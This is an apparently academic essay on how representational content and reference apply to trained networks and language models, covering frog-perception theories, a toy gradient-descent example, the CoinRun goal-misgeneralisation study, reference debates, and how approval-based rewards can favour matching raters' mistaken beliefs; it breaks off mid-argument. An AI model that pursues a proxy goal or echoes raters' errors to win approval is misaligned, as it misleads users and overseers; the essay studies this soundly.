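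Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, argues that the frog's state represents a flying insect. Catching an insect leads to swallowing it, digesting it and eventually having offspring, and selection favoured the whole sequence. To pick out one step, Papineau borrows Neander's idea of a specific function, the most immediate effect that a component is supposed to have. A heart's specific function is to pump blood, because if the blood then carries no oxygen, the fault may lie with the lungs. The prey-catching system has likewise done its job once it has caught an insect, even if the frog fails to swallow it. Papineau had previously argued that the frog's state has no determinate content, since it could equally belong to a system for catching, swallowing or digesting prey, but he changed his mind because of Neander's idea.

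The three theories disagree about which strikes are errors:

| Theory | Content of the frog's state | Strike at a moving pellet | Strike at a poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Food | Error | Error |
| Papineau | Flying insect | Error | Correct |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct |

Neander objected that Millikan's reasoning would make the content something like "uninfected food with no crow about" rather than just "food", because a strike wouldn't have helped the frog if the fly was infected or a crow was standing nearby. Millikan replied that the frog's visual system receives no signals that carry such detailed information, so it can't have the function of reporting it. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) raises a similar problem for Papineau. The frog has no other system for making sure that its prey isn't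 poisonous, so it is unclear why the function is to catch flying insects rather than non-poisonous flying insects.

Neander's choice avoids these additions, but it is less useful for explaining failure. Shea imagines a toad that moves to a place full of small dark moving things that are not flies. We can explain why the toad goes hungry by saying that it keeps mistaking these things for flies. This explanation is unavailable on Neander's theory, because the toad's visual states are all correct.

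### How far away the content lies

The candidates for what the frog's state represents differ in two ways. The fly and the pattern on the retina are at different points on the causal chain, while "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" describe the same object at the same point. Shea treats these as separate problems, distality and specificity, and solving one need not solve the other.

Dretske illustrated the problem of distance with ocean bacteria that can't survive in oxygen-rich water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The magnets have misled the bacteria if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the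 direction of the local magnetic field. The magnets helped past bacteria by indicating where there was little oxygen, and they did that by indicating the direction of the field.

Dretske suggested that a state is about a distant thing, rather than the nearby signals of it, only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect that thing. No fixed list of nearby signals would then match everything that can activate the state. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning ends when a creature dies, which completes the list. The objection is stronger for a trained network, since its list is complete as soon as its weights stop changing.

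Shea solves the problem by asking which correlation explains success most directly. The frog's cell correlates with a pattern on the retina, perhaps very closely, but that correlation helps explain how frogs catch flies only because the pattern correlates with flies. The cell's correlation with flies explains their success without that extra step, so the cell's content concerns what is at the fly's location. For an image network whose task is to identify horses, the same reasoning favours contents about animals over contents about pixels.

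This still leaves several descriptions of what is at that location. Fodor supposed that, where frogs live, all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. A frog that snaps at one then always snaps at the other, and he concluded that natural selection can't favour either description. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that two properties can always occur together without having the same effects. Frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and dark.

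### Two features with the same loss

Gradient descent is a causal process too, but the loss depends only on the network's answers. If two features coincide in all the training data, a network has the same loss whichever one it relies on. A very small network shows what gradient descent does in that case.

Let f measure how strongly a horse shows up in the input and g how strongly grass does. The network has one weight for each:

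output = (weight of f × f) + (weight of g × g)

The correct output is 1 when there is a horse and 0 when there isn't. Both weights start at zero, and in every photograph of a horse, f and g are both 1. With squared error as the loss, each step changes the weights as follows:

change in weight of f = step size × (1 − output) × f

change in weight of g = step size × (1 − output) × g

Since f and g are equal, the weights grow at the same rate and stop when they add up to 1, so each ends at 0.5. The network then outputs 0.5 for a horse on sand and also for grass with no horse.

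Now suppose the grass is more prominent, so that g is 2 whenever f is 1. The weight of g then grows twice as fast as the weight of f. Learning stops when the weight of f plus twice the weight of g equals 1, which happens when f has weight 0.2 and g has weight 0.4.

| Inputs in training | Final weights | Output for the horse alone | Output for the grass alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1, g = 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
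| f = 1, g = 2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The second network responds four times as strongly to grass as to a horse, although both networks had the same task and the same correct answers. Weights of 1 and 0, which ignore the grass, or 0 and 0.5, which ignore the horse, would also have given a loss of zero. The prominence of the grass, rather than the task, determined how the network generalises.

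Starting weights matter as well. If f and g are equal but the weight of f starts at 0.4, the weights end at 0.7 and 0.3. A little weight decay would gradually remove this difference, but it wouldn't remove the effect of prominence. Weight decay reduces the sum of the squared weights, and 0.2 and 0.4 already have the smallest such sum of any pair that fits the second set of data.

A few photographs that separate the features change the solution that training eventually reaches. Suppose that 2% of the horse photographs in the second set show a horse on sand. The loss is then zero only when the weight is 1 for the horse and 0 for the grass. Gradient descent quickly gets close to the old solution, then moves towards the new one about 300 times more slowly. If training stops early, the network may still depend mostly on grass.

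Larger networks also tend to represent some features more than others that predict equally well. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, trained networks on artificial images in which either of two features, such as shape and colour, was enough to determine the label. The networks mainly represented one of them, which tended to be the one that a linear probe could read more easily from the untrained network. In some cases, an easy feature that was a weak predictor of the label suppressed a harder one that was a good predictor.

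Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied how reliable each feature was and how easily a network could extract it. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer made networks rely too much on the easier feature at the expense of the more reliable one. So the calculation above may understate the problem for real networks, which have many hidden layers.

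Probes can also mislead us about which feature a network has adopted. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More*, trained networks to compute several features equally well. The simpler features, and those learned first, still accounted for more of the variation in the networks' activations. A feature can therefore dominate a network's states without mattering more to its answers.

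### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example of coinciding features in a trained agent comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player's character starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested it on levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran to the end of the level, often without collecting the coin. Agents trained with the coin moved in a small percentage of levels missed it much less often.

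They called the first agent's behaviour goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, but it never distinguished between getting the coin and getting to the end.

Suppose the agent has an internal state that becomes active when the end of a level comes into view and makes the agent head there. The state could mean "the coin is there" or "the end of the level is there". If it means the coin is there, it was wrong whenever the researchers had moved the coin. If it means the end of the level is there, it was right even then, and the agent was pursuing something its trainers didn't care about.

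Papineau's specific functions don't help much with this choice. They distinguish successive steps, such as catching an insect and swallowing it, but in training the agent reached the end and touched the coin at almost the same moment.

### Letting later behaviour decide

The agent ran to the end when it could have taken the coin, which is good evidence about what drives it. That may be all that matters to someone who wants to predict where the agent will run next, but it may not settle whether the agent's state was about the end all along.

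This approach has several problems as an account of content. The answer may depend on the test, since an agent that prefers the end to the coin might still run to the coin in a level with no visible end. The test might also give no clear answer for a network like the small one above, which with equal inputs outputs 0.5 for either feature alone. Both features will seem to be the content if later layers act on any value above 0.4, and neither will if they require 0.6.

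The more basic problem is again the disjunction problem. If the agent's state represents whatever activates it in later tests, then the state never misrepresented the coin's location, no matter how often the agent missed the coin.

Buckner's forward-looking theory avoids this, but it has the same difficulty here as with the horse unit. Further training with the coin in different places would probably make the state track the coin better, whereas rewarding the agent for reaching the end would make it track the end better. So on his theory, what the state represents would depend on which training the developers were likely to choose.

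### Letting past success decide

Shea looks instead at why the behaviour succeeded in the past. One of his examples is very close to CoinRun. A rainforest frog lays its eggs in small pools of water, almost all of which are inside pitcher plants. It finds the pools by the look, smell and typical location of the plants. But its eggs need water, and a pool outside a pitcher plant would do just as well. Shea concludes that the frog's state represents water, although the frog detects plants.

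In CoinRun, the end of the level is like the pitcher plant and the coin is like the water. Training strengthened the agent's behaviour because touching the coin produced a reward, and reaching the end without the coin would have produced none. On this account, the state represents the coin's location, and it was wrong in the levels where the researchers had moved the coin. Shea explicitly rejects the idea that simple systems can represent only what they can discriminate, so this holds even though the agent couldn't tell the difference.

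This answer depends on how the game's code assigns reward, which isn't part of the agent or its loss. Suppose a programmer had written the game so that reaching the last column of the level produced the reward, and the coin there was decoration. The agent would have received the same images and rewards, and could have ended up with the same weights. But reaching the end would explain its success, so by this answer its state would represent the end. A researcher would have to read the game's code as well as study the network to find out what the state represents.

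This result follows from using content to explain how a system came to succeed in its surroundings, because the two agents succeeded for different reasons. But content assigned this way does not predict what an agent will do, since both agents would run to the end of a level even if the coin were somewhere else. Anyone relying on such an agent needs to know what triggers its behaviour as well as what its states are about.

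Shea's approach can describe both if the network has enough parts. He holds that complex perceptual systems represent features such as size and shape in the process of representing flies, especially if one state serves many later processes. He also thinks that states with different effects on later processing will usually have different contents. Suppose one state in the CoinRun agent registers the wall at the end of the level and helps the agent time its jumps, while a later state directs the agent towards the reward. The first state would then represent the wall and the second the coin, and the agent's mistake would occur between them, when it treats the wall as a sign of the coin. Researchers could test for this division by changing each state separately, as they did with the squares in Othello-GPT.

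The same approach gives an answer for the horse unit. "Horse" and "horse or cow at night" may have applied to the same training photographs, but the unit lowered the loss by registering horses. Shea argues that arbitrary disjunctions are poor candidates for causal explanations. He holds that if a frog's ancestors ate only three species of fly, "fly" or "flying nutritious object" would explain their success better than a list of the three. Likewise, if no cow at night ever contributed to the horse unit's success, adding cows makes the explanation worse, so the unit is about horses and its response to the cow is an error. This is a better reason for choosing "horse" than one based on mutual information, although it relies on a judgement about which explanations are good.

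Even so, some choices remain open. Shea accepts that nothing determines whether the frog's state represents "fly" or "flying nutritious object", and he uses the word "flyish" for what the two have in common. He expects a state's content to be more determinate when the state has served more varied purposes. For example, many animals have a system for comparing the sizes of groups. Its states correlate with both the number of objects and their total surface area, but only number explains the system's success across many kinds of objects. A CoinRun agent, by contrast, had only one kind of task, and its success never depended on whether an object was a coin or another round yellow thing in the same place.

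### Accepting more than one content

Bergman thinks philosophers should stop trying to remove this kind of indeterminacy. A word like "bald" has no exact boundary, yet people use it successfully because its possible meanings fall within limits. It clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. Similarly, the frog's state could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", but no one proposes that it means "pellet" or "distant helicopter".

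His positive argument is that philosophers can't agree on which answer a good theory should give for the frog. He thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. Their disagreement isn't very strong evidence by itself, since philosophers also disagree about many questions that do have answers. But he adds a more useful proposal, that such a state has several contents, each with its own explanatory role. "Food" explains why snapping helped frogs survive, and "small dark moving thing" explains what triggers the snapping. Each side in the dispute can then keep its preferred content and need only drop the claim that it is the only one.

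In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) sets two requirements for a theory of this kind. It should account for the contents that people actually attribute to states, including their disagreements, and it should let content play its usual roles, including setting a standard of correctness, making sense of behaviour and indicating how things are. Bergman argues that indeterminate theories can meet both requirements, but he now thinks that vagueness is most likely a different phenomenon. One difference, already noted in his earlier paper, is that a vague word has clear cases that everyone accepts. For some states, however, each candidate content can be true while another is false, so the truth of one candidate doesn't guarantee agreement that the state is correct.

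In CoinRun, "the coin is there" and "the end is there" were true together during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the first became false and the second stayed true. On Bergman's view, the agent's state was then wrong about the coin and right about the end, and there is no further fact about whether it was simply wrong. This description seems accurate, and it keeps both the explanation of past success and the prediction of future behaviour. It is harmless as long as people state which content they mean. If someone reports only that the agent "represents the coin", listeners will wrongly expect it to go where the coin is.

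Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that worries about determinacy are misguided in a scientific theory, which might make this discussion unnecessary. They say so briefly, in a footnote that cites Shea, and don't argue for it at length. Their view is plausible for "fly" and "flying nutritious object", because a biologist could explain everything the frog does without choosing between them. It is less plausible for the coin and the end, because those two contents give different accounts of why the agent failed, and a scientist studying the failure would want to know which is right, or in what respect each is right.

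### Contents that match no human concept

"Coin" and "end of the level" are both human categories, and the agent's state might fit neither. Cappelen and Dever take this possibility seriously in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. The instances it points out include several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, or it might not fit any category people have.

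They propose two ways of dealing with such contents. People could approximate them with the nearest contents of their own, or they could adopt the system's category by introducing a new word for it. If the system identified the factor correctly, a word such as "gloobish" could mean whatever the system was picking out. The second method requires a definite category for the word to pick out, so it can't settle which of several coinciding features a state represents.

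Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, argues that examples like the unknown factor are less alien than they seem. He compares them with "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. The word is strange, but it is still a predicate, because it applies to some things and not to others, as "green" does. Eklund reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure, such as one without predicates or one whose sentences have no conditions under which they are true. Cappelen and Dever also mention such languages, but Eklund points out that they don't ask whether these are possible.

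The CoinRun agent might respond to a weighted mixture of the coin, the wall and the direction of travel, much as the small network with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 responds to a mixture of two features. No ordinary word stands for that mixture, but a researcher could write a formula for it. Under Eklund's distinction, the content would be unfamiliar in the way that "grue" is, and nothing in the experiment suggests the deeper kind of strangeness. "The end of the level" could then serve as an approximation, and researchers could measure its accuracy by checking how often it predicts the agent's movements in new levels.

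We could have an exact formula for everything that activates the state and still not know when the state is wrong. We would also need a reason to count some of those cases as errors, such as the fact that only the coin ever produced a reward.

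## Judging whether a model's words refer

Unlike the agent in CoinRun, which only moves, a language model produces names, so we can also ask whether a word like "Peano" in its output refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano.

Whether a model's words refer is a separate question from whether its internal states are about anything. A photocopier can produce a page on which "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare, though nothing inside the machine is about him. A network could also have a unit that is about horses even if its only output is a number that nobody has given a meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière link the two questions because they derive the meaning of a model's output from the states that help produce it. Other theories don't link them, and on some of these a model's words could refer to the world even if its states represented only text.

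### Names and the chains behind them

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with a logic student, Luke, who sends it in a text message. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's sentence is about Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

Now suppose Luke has heard of Peano only from a short article that made the same mistake. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. The message is false, so something else must connect the name to Peano.

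According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, that connection is historical. In outline:

1. Someone gives a thing a name.
2. Other people learn the name from that person and pass it on.
3. A later use of the name refers to the thing at the start of this chain, whatever the speaker believes about it.

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words like "water". He imagined Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes seems just like water but is a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because each population has used it for the liquid on its own planet. Putnam added that speakers often defer to experts, so someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false by calling an elm a beech.

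Theories like these are called externalist because they hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Mandelkern and Linzen use them to answer the objection that a language model has access only to the form of words. They agree that form alone doesn't determine reference. But the words in training text have histories of use, which can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no knowledge of those histories and, like Luke, has only text to go on.

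### What joining a chain requires

On this account, a model's "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models belong to one, but they reply to some reasons for doubt. One is that membership might require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Language models should be able to do this, since relations between words are what they learn best.

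Membership might also require an intention, and how serious this is depends on which intention:

- **To refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs.** Luke's case shows that reference doesn't work this way.
- **To use the name as the community does, after consciously thinking about it.** This is too demanding, because children use names without ever thinking about reference.
- **To conform to the community's use, without necessarily being able to say so.** Luke meets this condition and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model does.

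They end with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to converse normally, most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. This is good reason to think reference doesn't require seeing or touching things. It helps less with the condition they leave open, because Izzy is a person and could easily have the intention that a model may lack.

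Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that current models have no mental states like ours, but argues that reference does not require any intention they cannot form. On his view, names and many general terms in a model's output can inherit their reference from the training data. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names connect to human chains of communication, but allows that the model's output can be meaningful and true or false.

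### Using words that already have a meaning

Jumbly Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that most philosophers have wrongly started from theories about how mental states get their content. Grindrod doubts that pre-training gives a model's states any function concerning the world, so those theories would probably imply that its output is meaningless. Theories of language may give a different answer, because a speaker uses words that already have a meaning. Even if people needed intentions to establish a language's conventions, following those conventions might not require them.

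Grindrod applies two such theories. According to Gareth Evans's theory, each name belongs to a naming practice, which includes a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Some members of the community, called producers, deal with the bearer directly and can recognise it, so they can add to this information. The rest are consumers, who rely on what producers have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses.

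Grindrod cites models' ability to classify names without special training as evidence that they have absorbed naming practices. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", the task is to label Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show which of the many people called Barbara the name refers to. Partly because people share names, Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that other facts, such as how the conversation continues, might settle the reference.

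The other theory, Millikan's, explains the meaning of words by their function, as it does for beavers' splashes. People keep using a form of words because it does something for both speaker and hearer. For example, people keep making statements partly because statements often give hearers true beliefs. A particular statement has this function because it reproduces earlier ones, whatever the speaker is thinking. The ants' sentence doesn't reproduce anything, but a model's words derive from the uses in its training text.

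Grindrod adds that a word's function must help explain why the word appears on a given occasion. This excludes a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one. Grindrod thinks a large model meets the condition, because training made it sensitive to the reasons people use words where they do. But it might be sensitive only to the patterns those reasons leave in text. The argument therefore partly depends on the earlier dispute over whether a model tracks text or the world.

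### The argument from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main evidence comes from ambiguous words. Sita mistakes a baseball bat in a window for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is and naturally assume that she means the baseball bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" means here.

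Sita might instead overhear the sentence and repeat it without knowing which kind of bat the first speaker meant. The first speaker's intention then determines the meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that such deference happens, but they think it also requires an intention. They cite Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

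They extend the argument to all words, because any string of letters could have countless meanings. "Boot", for example, refers to footwear in Canada but can refer to part of a car in Britain, so a speaker must somehow settle on one set of conventions, though not necessarily consciously. Sita has one concept for the animal called a bat and another for the sports equipment, and to intend one meaning, it can be enough that the corresponding concept led her to say the word.

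Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing comparable, because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. Names raise the same problem. If a famous boxer were the main source of "Muhammad" in the training data, the causal theory might imply that the name still refers to him when a model uses it to tell another Muhammad his credit score.

But "bat" has a single vector only when it enters the network. Later layers revise that vector using the surrounding words, so it can differ between a sentence about caves and one about baseball. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) describes how training separates the two senses of "racket" in this way. Researchers could test whether a model uses the difference by replacing its state for one kind of bat with its state for the other, then checking whether the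 continuation changes from flying to hitting. If it did, the model would have something close to Sita's two concepts. Neither that result nor the shared input vector would show whether the states are about bats or only about how people use the word.

Stone and Stojnić also reject the premise that meaning requires the right intention. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake, and so use the word "bat" without intending to. They argue that a word's meaning depends on which entry in the speaker's mental vocabulary produced it, and on where that entry came from. For example, the "racket" used in tennis goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that means noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound.

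In another of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but sends it to a nurse, who then tests a patient. It would be strange to tell the nurse that the message had no meaning. These cases show that words can mean something different from what the speaker had in mind. They are weaker evidence that words can have meaning when whatever produced them has no intentions, since the doctor and the tennis player both meant to say something.

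Stone and Stojnić add that people who call a chatbot's statement false already treat it as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think users pretend that a competent speaker produced the words. This gives the output only an "ersatz meaning", but a statement can still be false within the pretence.

### A name that the model invents

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin by defending the idea that a model's words can refer even if the model has no beliefs or intentions. An author's words refer in a basic way, and copies of them refer derivatively, even if the copying is accidental, as when a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier. New sentences can also have derivative meaning if the process that produces them preserves both the words and the intelligibility of the original text. For example, a program that swaps the names in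 sentences might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model isn't sensitive to intelligibility. If a community used exactly the same sentences as English speakers but with different meanings, its texts would produce a model with the same weights and outputs. An externalist can accept this, because the case closely resembles Twin Earth, where speakers with the same beliefs refer to different things. The example also changes only what the texts mean, since they would still be intelligible to that community.

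Names that a model makes up are harder to explain as derivative reference. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and give true facts about that person under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the model couldn't have inherited the reference. Lederman and Mahowald also propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of text characters and name its parts, so that even the things it named would be new.

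They consider four groups of people whose intentions might give such a name its reference:

| Possible source | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated answers in training | Models without this training can probably do the task too |
| Developers | The same model might have been built for a purpose other than conversation, and its names would seem to refer just as well |
| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance |
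| Readers | Readers can also interpret marks that the wind makes in sand |

They find the appeal to readers the most promising of these, but they argue that a simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore count the invented name as some evidence that models have intentions.

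A less demanding explanation may be that people often introduce a name by describing its bearer, and a model could do the same using words whose reference it has inherited. "Committee of Public Safety" and "Thermidorian Reaction" would then help to pick out Robespierre without any new intention. But descriptions can be wrong, as Luke's was. GPT-4 also credited Starlight with a famous pamphlet defending the third estate, which fits Sieyès, another revolutionary, better than Robespierre.

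Researchers could check whether an internal state that is normally active for Robespierre is also active when the model writes "Marion Starlight". They could then replace it with the state for Danton and see whether the model changes the facts it gives. If it did, there would be a good case that the name's reference depends on what an internal state is about, even if the reference of ordinary names does not.

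### Reference as a profile

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that this debate relies too much on the idea that reference is a single link between a word and a thing. Rhee proposes that reference is a profile, a structured set of ways to identify something, describe it, distinguish it from other things, and draw inferences and correct mistakes about it. A person's profile for Paris might include memories of a visit, a map, facts about France and feelings about the city. Two people can have very different profiles and still talk about the same place, as long as their profiles overlap enough for them to understand and correct each other.

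A causal chain may explain why "Paris" is still connected to the French capital, but not how a model selects what is relevant from what it has learned about the name. To complete "Paris is the capital of", a model needs different information than it does to continue a passage about Paris, Texas. Rhee suggests that human practices leave patterns in text, and that training turns these into numerical relations spread across the network. A model's profile would therefore derive from human profiles, but lack the perceptions and memories that support the human ones.

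This helps with the problem of the two Muhammads, because context can bring up information about one person and not the other. But a profile alone can't determine reference. Luke's profile for "Peano" fits Gödel better, and people on Earth and Twin Earth could have matching profiles for "water". Rhee presents the proposal as an extension of externalism, which seems right, since the history of a name can settle what it refers to while the profile explains how well someone can use it.

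In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) also combines internal structure with external history, but their roles depend on the type of word. He suggests that a model's internal organisation is the more natural basis for the reference of colour words, and chains of communication for the reference of proper names.

### Relying on a statement about a named thing

Stone and Stojnić quote the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It listed almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled his children in one. Suppose a chatbot tells another parent that a particular camp is open on Friday.

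If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model can join a chain of use, the answer is about the camp whose name reached the model through its training text or the prompt. The answer is then true or false, but that isn't a reason to believe it, since Luke also referred to Peano. If the model made up the name, the answer may not be about a camp that happens to share it. The parent should therefore check where the name came from as well as whether the camp is open.

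On Grindrod's version of Evans's theory, the chatbot is only a consumer of the camp's name. If the camp changes its opening days, someone has to supply the new information to the chatbot. The parent would do better to ask a producer, such as someone who works at the camp.

Lederman and Mahowald's discussion adds a complication if the chatbot has made up a label for the camp, such as "the lakeside option", because the parent then needs to find out which camp the label stands for before checking anything else. Following Rhee's proposal, the parent could ask about the camp's address, its owners and how it differs from others with similar names. If the answers mix details of two camps, the statement about Friday may be true of one and false of the other.

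If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the chatbot hasn't told the parent anything. The parent can still learn that the camp is open by interpreting the words in the most useful way. But the reason to trust them has to be that such answers, read this way, are usually correct, not that someone has vouched for them. A driver trusts a fuel gauge in a similar way, because it has been accurate before.

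## Working out what a proxy reward selects for

Developers who train a language model on ratings usually can't check every answer against the facts, so they reward answers according to whether raters approve of them. If raters approve of an answer exactly when it is true, the rewards are the same as if the developers had checked every fact. But if raters also approve of some false answers, training strengthens whatever produced those.

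According to theories that define a state's function by what it was selected for, a state that training preserved because it won raters' approval may have the function of tracking what raters approve of, whether or not what they approve of is true. Such a state would be working properly even when it led the model to repeat a rater's mistake.

### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models most clearly acquire states about the world during post-training. In their hypothetical example, judges compare pairs of answers from a model that already follows instructions, and choose between them only by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimisation then makes the preferred answers more probable and the others less probable, without first training a separate model of the judges' preferences. On this account, training selects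 internal states because they help the model give accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the facts.

The model can still make many mistakes, just as a predator detector can. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to subjects where the training emphasised accuracy. They think rewards for helpful and harmless answers also involve the world, because whether advice helps or harms someone depends on what happens when they follow it.

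Grindrod objects that a relatively marginal procedure could hardly determine whether a model's states have content, since most of what makes these models impressive comes from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content doesn't require impressive abilities, since many simple organisms have states with content. Their reply seems right, because even a short period of training can be why a state persists.

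*Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that feedback rewarding truthful answers can make truth part of the standard of correctness for a pre-trained model's states, and that the states can then become beliefs.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disagrees, holding that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and ratings. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) gives this view some support. Like Cojocariu, it stresses that a model is connected to the world through people, and it adds that people can distort the truth. This shows that the connection is fallible, but a child who learns about Australia from fallible teachers still has beliefs about Australia, not about the teachers.

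A better argument for the human-belief reply is that the reward depends on what the judge believes. A judge who tries to prefer the true answer can only prefer the one that seems true. The facts affect the rating by affecting the judge's belief, so the belief explains the rating more directly. Shea used this kind of directness to choose the fly over the pattern on the frog's retina, and here it favours the judge's belief over the fact. However, if each judge checked the facts separately, the facts explain why the judges agree, as with the independent reports of the closed bridge. How much this helps Coelho Mollo and Millière depends on how often the judges are wrong and what kind of mistakes they make.

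### A thousand claims

Suppose a model labels 1,000 claims as true or false and earns a point whenever the raters agree with its label. The raters are wrong about 200 of the claims.

| Policy | Points on the 800 claims that raters judge correctly | Points on the 200 that they misjudge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the truth | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Follow the raters' beliefs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

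Only the 200 misjudged claims separate the two policies, and on those the reward favours error. Let p be the probability that the model gives the raters' label on a misjudged claim:

expected reward = 800 + 200p

Any increase in p raises the reward. The other 800 claims don't offset this gain, and adding more of them wouldn't change that, because both policies give them the same labels.

Suppose the developers leave out the 200 claims, perhaps because the raters said they were unsure about them. Both policies then earn 800, so the reward no longer favours either content. Which one the model adopts depends on other things, such as which feature is easier to extract, as it does when two features coincide under a correct reward.

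So neither side of the dispute can be right about post-training in general. If the training set includes the 200 claims, matching the raters' beliefs explains all of a successful model's reward, while matching the truth explains only part of it. If the training set leaves those claims out, both explain the reward equally well, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's reading is at least as good as its rival.

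The calculation also assumes that the model can predict which claims the raters will misjudge. It can't if the errors are random slips of attention. The true label then has an 80% chance of matching the rater's label on every claim, so following the truth scores about 800 points, and no policy does better on average unless it memorises individual ratings. If 100 of the errors come from a common misconception and the other 100 are slips, the best policy follows the raters on the misconception and the truth everywhere else, which scores about 900 points. Confident raters who share a false belief can therefore distort what a model's states track much more than careless raters with the same error rate.

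### Where the link to truth can break

Suppose one of the misjudged claims is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the trained model labels it true. There are three places where the model's connection with the truth may have broken:

- **What the output is for.** Training strengthened the label because raters agreed with it, so the label may serve to win agreement and not to report the facts.
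- **What a belief-like state tracks.** The model may have a state that it uses as information about which city is the capital. That state might track the real capital, the city that raters think is the capital, or the city that people mention most.
- **What a goal-like state aims at.** The model may have a state that steers its choice between possible answers. That state might favour accurate answers, answers that raters will like, or something that usually pleases raters, such as a confident tone. The model might also have no such state.

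A score of 1,000 points is evidence only about a model's output. A model could get that score with a state that tracks raters' beliefs, or with one that tracks the truth plus a memorised list of 200 exceptions. The two models would give the same labels in training but different ones when given a new misconception.

It may seem that a model trained to match mistaken people would lose track of the facts, but matching them can require knowing the facts. Suppose a rater judges claims about the temperature of a room using a thermometer that reads 5 degrees too high. The model has data from an accurate sensor but can't see the rater's thermometer. The rater's belief is:

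believed temperature = actual temperature + 5

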